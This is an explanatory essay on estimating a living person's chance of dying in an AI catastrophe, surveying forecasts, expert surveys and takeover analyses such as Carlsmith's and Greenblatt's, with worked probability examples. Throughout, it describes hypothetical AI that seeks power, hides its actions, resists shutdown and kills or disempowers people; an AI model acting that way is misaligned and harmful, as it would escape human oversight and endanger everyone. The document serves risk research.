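# AI catastrophe as a cause of death for people alive today

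## The argument that AI could kill people alive today

Some AI researchers expect machines to surpass people at almost every task within a few decades, and some of those researchers think the machines might then kill everyone. If they are right, AI is a possible cause of death for people alive today. Its probability is much harder to estimate than that of dying from cancer or a road accident, because such a catastrophe has never happened, so there are no death records to count. But anyone willing to assign probabilities to the forecasts can estimate a particular person's chance of dying this way and compare it with those other risks.

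Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, and its arrival means the year it first exists. Extinction is the death of every human being. Writers on the subject often use the wider term "existential catastrophe" for any event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. This includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive without power over their own affairs.

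The usual argument that AI could kill people is that humans could lose control of it. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022) gave a short version in *Post 45*. Specifying the right objective for an AI system is notoriously hard, and a system with a wrong objective may have an incentive to seek power and compete with people, especially if it is very capable, can plan, and understands what it would gain from power over people. Nanda compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, which survive mainly because people want them to. Nanda thought it far from obvious that the argument holds, but plausible enough to put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% or more.

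### The premises

The argument for a personal risk is short:

1. Superhuman AI may arrive during the lifetimes of people who are alive now.
2. If it does, it may kill most or all of the people then living.
3. So each person alive now, including each child, has some chance of dying because of AI.

The two premises are factual forecasts. Nobody can check them yet, but the evidence for and against them comes from computer science, economics and the history of technology, and moral views have no bearing on it. The conclusion follows only because the words "if it does" limit the second premise to AI that arrives while people now living are still alive. Without those words, someone could accept that AI could arrive by 2050 and that AI could kill everyone, but reject the conclusion because they believe only a far more advanced AI in 2300 would be dangerous.

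The phrase "most or all" is also deliberate. Killing everyone would be very hard, as Nanda pointed out, since that includes Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. Because survivors might rebuild, whether a few remain matters a great deal to someone mainly concerned with the distant future, but much less to someone asking about their own death.

The list contains no moral claims. To conclude from it that somebody should act, one has to add that it is bad when a living person dies early, which nearly everyone already accepts. No claim about future people is needed, because the argument counts only people alive today. Philosophers who hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is good or bad only for people who exist and lives never begun count for nothing, can therefore accept every item in the list. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference article *Ethics of existential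 risk* notes that even for philosophers who deny that future people matter morally, a catastrophe would still cut short every life in progress.

### Where the argument came from

For years, the people most worried about AI tended to defend their worry by pointing to future generations. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) described the standard motivation for reducing existential risk as the vast future that is possible if humanity does not go extinct. That motivation relies on a "total" view of population ethics, on which creating a person who will have fifty happy years is as good as adding fifty happy years to an existing person's life. On this view, the enormous number of possible future people outweighs everything else. Many people do not accept this view, so Lewis counted only the years that living people would lose. Assuming a 1% chance of extinction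 from any cause over the century, and guessing what it would cost to lower that chance, Lewis estimated a cost of about $9,200 per year of life saved. This was worse value than the best global health charities but better than extra health spending in rich countries.

The question became a public dispute in the spring of 2022, largely because of money and publicity. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, was putting much of its effort into longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill had a book on the subject, *What We Owe the Future*, due out that August. The FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker named after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had a target of at least $100 million for the year. According to an analysis summarized in *#1*, the April issue of van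 der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter *Future Matters*, this made it the second-largest funder of longtermist work. Newcomers who asked why they should care about AI were likely to hear first about the people who would live in the distant future.

In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, objected to introducing the subject through longtermism. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Someone aged 50 in 2022 would be 80 in 2052. So he wrote, in phrasing he admitted was deliberately inflammatory, that AI might kill you and everyone you know if you are under about 50. People can understand that warning without first accepting a disputed philosophy about the year 30,000. Alexander argued that longtermism rarely changes what people working on these risks do, and that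 it leads critics to dispute the philosophy instead of the more important question of whether the chance of dying soon is really high. He did not say longtermism was false, and he thought that philosophers who believe it should say so.

Nanda had made nearly the same case two months earlier. He was skeptical of total utilitarianism and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but he thought a 1% chance of extinction from AI in his lifetime was reason enough to work on the problem. Alexander had read Nanda's post and apologized in the comments for accidentally repeating its thesis. Another post on the same forum, from July 2022, compared the risk from AI with other causes of death for young men.

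Some replies to Alexander affect the calculation. Van der Merwe and Stafforini observed that "existential risk" is itself defined by humanity's long-term potential, so switching labels doesn't really avoid relying on the future. They allowed that Alexander might just mean extinction. Their point is fair, and it is a reason to calculate with deaths rather than "existential catastrophe". MacAskill, replying under Alexander's post, worried that people who care about AI only for their own sake may notice how much they stand to gain from it, including very long lives, and decide that they want it sooner.

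Another commenter there doubted that the personal argument is more persuasive than longtermism. In this person's experience, newcomers took the basic ideas of longtermism seriously more readily than the suggestion that AI might kill them. The commenter thought Alexander had replaced a philosophical controversy with an empirical one. That seems right, and it is the argument's main drawback. A longtermist can think the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years is only one in a thousand and still rank it among the world's most important problems, because so many future lives depend on it. For someone who counts only living people, far fewer lives are at stake, so the problem's importance depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is.

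Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* later extended the reasoning from individuals to governments. It argues that the longtermist case goes too far because it implies that society should reduce existential risk even at extreme sacrifice to the present generation. Democratic governments cannot base policy on that, so the paper uses standard cost-benefit analysis instead. The argument about personal risk has meanwhile reached a much larger audience. In September 2026, several current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly warned that AI could kill everyone (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026; Reuters, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*, 2026).

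### The ideas the calculation needs

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year of arrival. Cotra's two figures come from a timeline for transformative AI, a milestone close to superhuman AI but defined differently. The 2052 figure is the median, meaning a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by then and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never.

The death risk given arrival, or *d*, is the chance that AI kills a given living person if superhuman AI arrives in that person's lifetime. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives while she is alive, and a 5% chance overall that it kills her. Her *d* is then 10%, because the entire 5% comes from the half of cases in which superhuman AI arrives. People often quote a single "risk from AI" without saying whether they mean *d* or the overall chance. The two differ by a factor of two in this example,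 and could differ by a factor of ten for someone who expects superhuman AI to arrive much later.

Yearly and cumulative chances are easy to confuse as well. If something has the same chance *h* of happening in each year, given that it has not happened yet, then the chance that it happens at some point within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the yearly chance is 6.7%, adding it up over ten years gives 67%, but the formula gives 50%. The sum is too high because each year's chance applies only if nothing happened in the earlier years. When the yearly chance is very small, the two methods give nearly the same result, so adding is a reasonable approximation.

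A life table does this job for ordinary mortality, meaning death from everything except an AI catastrophe. The latest official American one is by Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*. It follows an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns through life, with the death rates of 2024 applied at every age. Of these, 97,329 reach the age of 35 and 95,262 reach 45. So 2,067 of the 97,329 die in between, and a 35-year-old's chance of dying within ten years is about 2.1%. (Ten times the yearly chance at 35 would give only 1.7%, since the risk rises with age.)

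The table also lists the average years of life remaining at each age. Subtracting someone's age from life expectancy at birth gives too low a figure. For a 70-year-old, that method gives 79 − 70 = 9 years, whereas the table shows 16, because life expectancy at birth also counts people who die before 70. The table uses death rates from a single period, and nobody knows what the rates will be in the 2070s, when a child who is 5 now will be 50. If medicine keeps improving, the table overstates that child's ordinary risks.

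The last idea is expected value, the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Alexander's post compares lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain with a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the first option is worth 1 billion × 0.1, or 100 million deaths avoided. The second is worth 10 billion × 0.01, which is also 100 million. A person who counts only the living should be indifferent between them, while a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, for the sake of everyone who could be born afterwards. The second option would save either everyone or no one, and 100 million is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by probability.

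### One family and three sets of inputs

An imaginary American family with a child of 5, a parent of 35 and a grandparent of 70 illustrates the steps. Their ordinary risks come from the figures for both sexes combined in the table by Arias and colleagues.

| | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of dying within ten years | Average years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, 5 | 0.015% (1 in 6,800) | 0.14% | 74.5 |
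| Parent, 35 | 0.17% (1 in 600) | 2.1% | 45.6 |
| Grandparent, 70 | 1.8% (1 in 55) | 24% | 16.0 |

The grandparent's yearly risk of dying is more than a hundred times the child's, so the same added danger from AI would be a small proportional increase for the grandparent and a very large one for the child.

The AI side of the calculation uses three sets of inputs. Each assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, which the median fixes.

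| Inputs | Median arrival | Yearly chance of arrival | Chance of arrival within ten years | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 years away | 1.7% | 16% | 1% |
| Middle | 10 years away | 6.7% | 50% | 5% |
| High | 3 years away | 21% | 90% | 25% |

The three rows are illustrations, not forecasts. The middle row is not a best guess, and there is no reason to average the three. They pair early arrival of superhuman AI with high danger only to keep the number of cases down. Many people would combine the two differently, for example by expecting superhuman AI in three years but thinking it very unlikely to kill anyone.

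The constant yearly chance is also a simplification. Under the middle inputs, if ten years pass without superhuman AI, the median arrival date is still ten years away, though real forecasters would have revised their view by then. The assumption keeps the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand, and the results show why age matters. With the low inputs, superhuman AI has about a 24% chance of arriving within the grandparent's 16 remaining years and about a 73% chance of arriving within the child's 74.5.

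### The order of the calculation

1. Define the event. A takeover that leaves people alive is not a death, and a disaster that kills half of humanity kills a given person only about half the time.
2. Choose the inputs, a timeline and a *d*, and make sure both refer to the same kind of AI and the same kind of event.
3. Compute one person's chance of being killed, allowing for the possibility that something else kills that person first.
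4. Compare the result with ordinary causes of death, over the same period and at the same age.
5. Add up expected deaths and lost years of life across everyone now alive.
6. Vary the inputs, to find out which conclusions depend on a particular date or probability.
7. Count the benefits. The same AI might cure diseases that would otherwise have killed the grandparent, and perhaps the parent too.

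## Working out which AI catastrophes would kill a given person

People who work on AI often sum up their worry in one percentage, "p(doom)", which is their best guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. But they use "doom" for several different events, and in some of them nobody dies, so p(doom) can't simply be used as the death risk that the calculation needs. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained, some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

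Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported two such figures from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Things can go really badly without killing anyone, so Amodei's figure is compatible with a higher or lower risk of death than Hubinger's estimate.

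### The outcomes that "doom" can cover

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses for good any real influence over where civilization goes. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. Institutions might hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody can take them back, while people stay alive and perhaps even prosper. Collapse is awkward for a calculation about deaths, because it could kill most people or relatively few. It is easier to sort the outcomes by who dies:

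- Everyone dies.
- A large share of people die and the rest survive.
- People live on without power.
- People live on and humans stay in charge, but the future is much worse than it could have been, for example under a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

If humans lost power to AI but everyone survived, a given person's chance of dying would not rise, though they might dread that outcome for other reasons. Even extinction could in principle leave that chance unchanged. If people lost the ability to have children, humanity would end in about a century, but everyone now alive could still die of ordinary causes.

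### From outcomes to a chance of death

To get *d*, the death risk given arrival, take each outcome's probability if superhuman AI arrives, multiply it by the share of living people whom that outcome kills, and add up the results:

*d* = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome and *f* is the share of people killed. The outcomes must not overlap, and their probabilities, including the probability of no catastrophe, must add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented.

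| Outcome, if superhuman AI arrives | Probability | Share killed | Contribution to *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes control and everyone dies | 3% | 100% | 3% |
| AI takes control and half of all people die | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| AI takes control and kills nobody | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| An AI-assisted war or pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, and the world recovers | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A permanent dictatorship that kills few people | 10% | about 0% | about 0% |
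| No catastrophe | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5% |

This forecaster's *d* is 5%, the same as in the middle inputs. But the forecaster could honestly give a p(doom) of 3% (extinction), 10% (AI takes control) or 20% (any existential catastrophe). The extinction figure is too low to use as *d* because it leaves out disasters with survivors. The other two are too high because they include futures in which most or all people live.

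The share killed is an average over humanity, and a particular person's risk may differ from it. Extinction would kill everyone, but a pandemic might kill far more old people than children, and a war would kill more people in the countries fighting it. If the disaster that kills a tenth of humanity kills a fifth of 70-year-olds, the grandparent's *d* is 6% rather than 5%.

Whether a catastrophe kills a given person also depends on when it happens. If AI takes control in 2040 and its factories make the planet uninhabitable in 2200, humanity dies out, but everyone in the family will already have died of something else.

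### Carlsmith's estimate

One of the most widely used estimates comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
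| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
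| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the number unstable and subjective, and in May 2022 he added a note raising it to over 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he now expected such AI sooner or thought it more dangerous. When he left for Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about this kind of risk than the typical person there.

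None of the six premises is a claim that people die. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach. Extinction would qualify, and he listed it as one route to disempowerment. But he noted that an AI system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument with the same final step, from disempowerment to existential catastrophe.

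The July 2022 forum post that compared AI with other causes of death for young men nevertheless treated Carlsmith's figures as a chance of dying. It dropped his first premise and multiplied the probabilities of the other five to get a 7.9% chance that AI, once it exists, kills you. A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith was mainly concerned with disempowerment and that his estimate does not translate directly into a risk of extinction.

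Correcting the figure means dropping the last premise, because whether a disempowered humanity has lost its long-term potential doesn't affect who dies. Without that premise, the chance of disempowerment is 8.3%. If AI kills half of living people in such cases, disempowerment adds about 4% to *d*, roughly half the contribution assumed in the post. If AI kills a tenth of them, disempowerment adds under 1%.

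But Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes that people stop, some of which could kill many people. On his numbers, once such AI is feasible, there is about a 12% chance that power-seeking systems do over $1 trillion of damage before people stop them. His first premise also describes AI that beats the best humans at some important tasks, which is a lower bar than superhuman AI. A *d* taken from his report therefore needs a timeline for AI that meets his definition.

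A second case involves Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped create a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a figure of 50% from him in a list of estimates of the risk of human extinction. In 2023, after people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast, Christiano published separate guesses for separate questions:

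- 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.
- 22% that AI takes over.
- 20% that most people die within those ten years. This consists of 11% from an AI takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war.

The 50% in the list is close to his figure for a ruined future and more than twice his figure for most people dying, which is still short of extinction. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, from September 2026, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If control is lost, he wrote, "most people could die". Turning these percentages into a chance of death requires an estimate of how many people would die.

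### Whether an AI in control would kill people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. Soares had given some of the reasons earlier, in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People are clever opponents whom an AI would be unwise to leave alive, they might build rival AIs, and the AI could put the materials they depend on to other uses. On this view, an AI with almost any goal would have reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, because they would be either in the way or useful as raw material.

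Christiano replied to Soares that an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but that the chance of this was more like 50% than 99%. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure with more explicit reasoning in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if AIs whose aims seriously conflict with their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%.

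Greenblatt accepts much of the pessimists' case. He thinks everyone would die if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion large enough to destroy the biosphere. He disagrees with the pessimists about how strong that motive would need to be. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very weak preference might be enough. That preference could remain from training, or it could come from trade with other beings, such as aliens the AIs later meet, who would offer something in return for sparing humans.

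He thinks there is about an 85% chance that some such preference exists, and a 20% chance that it fails to help anyway. It could fail because the AIs are impatient, several of them are racing each other, or they never get around to something so minor. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a weak preference exists and is enough.

A weak preference would do little to protect people during the takeover itself. An AI that would happily spare people afterwards might still kill a great many of them to win, or to keep power once it had it. Greenblatt guesses that industrial expansion brings a 15% chance of extinction, the takeover another 5%, and an active wish to kill or alter people 4%. These add up to about a quarter. In the remaining three quarters of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the overall share is

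0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

His number depends on how he defines death and extinction. He counts it as death if someone's mind is changed without consent so thoroughly that they become a very different person. He counts extinction at any time within 300 years of the takeover, so it could come after everyone now living would have died anyway. He sets no deadline for the 50%, so some of those deaths could come late in a person's natural life.

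A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the outline of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. The commenter thought a preference for humans that survived training would more likely produce simulated people endlessly praising the AI than real people left in peace. On those estimates, nearly everyone would die. Sparing humans could also take a lot of resources, since a billionth of everything the AIs could reach might still be a whole galaxy. AIs with a slight preference for sparing humans would give that up only if an extra galaxy mattered little to them once they had a billion, and nobody knows whether it would.

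These are guesses about minds that do not exist yet, and Greenblatt called his own notes low-effort. But for one person's risk, this dispute matters less than the disagreement about how likely a takeover is. Suppose the chance of a takeover, given superhuman AI, is 10%. The takeover risk then adds 5 percentage points to *d* if half of people would die, and 9 if nine tenths would. Those figures differ by less than a factor of two, while estimates of the chance of a takeover differ by much more.

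### Whether AI could kill everyone

Some people doubt that AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described a test of that idea in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team of three hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an attempt could succeed, not how likely AI was to make one.

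The team thought that even if AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. They also thought ordinary climate change was unlikely to cause extinction, though far more extreme, deliberate warming could leave nowhere habitable. They judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but AI would have to find a way to reach communities that cut themselves off.

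The team concluded that in every case AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer judged that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it was possible. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of research on every suggested cause, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly concludes that human extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

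The RAND result is less reassuring for a person than for the species. Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But any one person would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, so in the formula that outcome is practically the same as extinction.

The team also studied deliberate attacks on a world that people still run, whereas in Greenblatt's main route to extinction, an AI that already has total power expands its industry and does not bother to keep anyone alive. The claim that extinction cannot happen by accident doesn't really answer him. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* made a related objection, that once people had lost control they would probably never regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to cause extinction.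 This is a good argument that humanity could die out, but it weakens the case that AI would kill people now alive, since an AI that waited even 120 years would kill almost none of them.

### Disasters that leave most people alive

An estimate of a person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe should include wars and pandemics that kill only part of humanity, which extinction estimates leave out. A 10% chance of an event that kills one person in ten adds one percentage point to a person's chance of dying, as much as a 1% chance of extinction does. These smaller disasters may well be much more likely than extinction.

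Christiano's 2023 guess of a 20% chance that most people die includes 9 percentage points from war, terrorism and other causes besides a takeover. It counts only disasters that kill more than half of humanity. The non-takeover part would have been larger if he had included disasters that kill a tenth or a third.

Disasters caused by people misusing AI could also come before an AI takeover. To take control, an AI system would have to be much better than current ones at long-term planning, avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of doing this. People who misuse AI can do the planning themselves, and Sienicki and Sienicki observe that misuse can cause severe harm even when the system has little autonomy.

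Armed forces are also already adopting AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* describes six ways that AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. According to the RAND team's analysis, a nuclear war that began this way would probably leave survivors. It could still kill a very large number of people, and it could happen without any AI that outperforms experts at everything.

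Because *d* covers only what happens if superhuman AI arrives, deaths that AI helps to cause before then need to be counted separately. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity were 1%, each person would face an extra 0.1% risk of death a year, starting now. The low, middle and high inputs leave out this part of the danger.

Only the risk that AI adds belongs in the entry. Wars and pandemics happened long before AI, and some future ones will involve AI without being caused by it. If the chance of a nuclear war over some period would be 5% without AI and is 6% with it, AI accounts for one percentage point. If AI made the war less likely, for instance by helping to identify false alarms, the entry would be negative.

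## Choosing an arrival date and a risk estimate

Calculating someone's chance of being killed by AI starts with a timeline and a value of *d*. Forecasters have published many similar figures, but few are exactly right for this calculation. Some are for AI that is less than superhuman. Many of the risk figures include outcomes in which people survive, and several have no date. The figures also become outdated quickly. For example, one well-known group moved its dates earlier by a year or more between August and November 2026.

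### When superhuman AI might arrive

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is the definition of superhuman AI, so the forecast can be used without conversion.

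Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. They then extended several trends to estimate when a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Most of the methods gave dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. They think superhuman AI could follow so soon after that point because AI would be speeding up its own improvement.

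The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so it is too high for anyone who expects a pause. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It also could not determine why its previous model had failed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's dates had hardly moved, and even the fastest version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The group had earlier made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. The new forecast moved so far because of one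 organization's estimate that it could easily move again.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Using a single year like this requires assuming it is a median, which is not always what forecasters mean.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates, based on a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). It asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave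 an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expect it in 2047 if it happens.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Multiplying medians is rough, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Panelists could also expect AGI some years before they expect most of their colleagues to admit it has arrived.

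The panel's forecasts have probably been too slow. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

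The largest published survey of AI researchers is now mostly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be 69 years after the first, so at least one of them reflects how the researchers interpreted the question. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed those results as "coming soon".

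### What surveys and panels give for the risk

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and ..." of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A differently worded question asked for the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was higher, at 10%, although loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome.

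The mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, since the median would still be 5% if everyone above it had answered 90%. But careless answers of 50% can inflate the mean more than the median. Neither figure is a *d*, because both include disempowerment, which people might survive. The question also has no deadline, so a respondent could have been thinking of the year 2300.

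The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is more useful here because it asks about deaths. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked its expert panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by its end. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the Institute, adds the experts' answers that don't assume either scenario, and forecasts that four leading AI models made in September on a similar question.

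| Median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

A catastrophe that meets this definition kills between a tenth of humanity and all of it. If an expert puts the chance of one by 2050 at 5%, the average person's chance of dying in it is therefore between 0.5% and 5%, and smaller disasters would add to that. The forecasts from AI models are interesting mainly because they come from a different kind of forecaster. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

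The institute published no superforecaster figure for this question, so the best-known comparison is still its 2022 tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people were 12% and about 2%, respectively. The organizers rewarded participants for persuading one another, but the gap barely narrowed over months of argument.

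Track records have not settled who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. Further answers due by 2030 may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years also have distinctive views on long-term risk, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Those answers won't test the extinction forecasts themselves, because almost everyone gave a very low chance of extinction by 2030.

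On one question, superforecasters were more worried than experts. In 2026 the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Most of the earlier disagreement between the groups may therefore have been about how far a disaster would spread, rather than whether AI would cause one, but the questions and the years differ too much to be sure.

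Estimates for supposedly similar events can differ widely. A chart in Axios, with data from MIT and the University of Queensland, gives experts' estimates of the chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030. They are 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% even for false information. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 0.3% for roughly the same years. "Catastrophic" evidently meant something much milder in the Axios chart, so its figures are not suitable as estimates of the chance of death.

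Estimates from named individuals vary even more. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Estimates can also change meaning when people repeat them. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of a very bad outcome, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 25% chance of human extinction.

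### The warnings of September 2026

Most people had never come across these numbers until September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers sounded measured in the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

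Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and his own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He defended Anthropic's efforts but admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence act in line with human values, and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that it could happen "in the next few years".

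Coxon, Marks and Hubinger were talking about different periods. Coxon's ended with the decade, about four years away. Neither he nor Marks gave a probability. Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% for the period to September 2036. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omitted the "more than".

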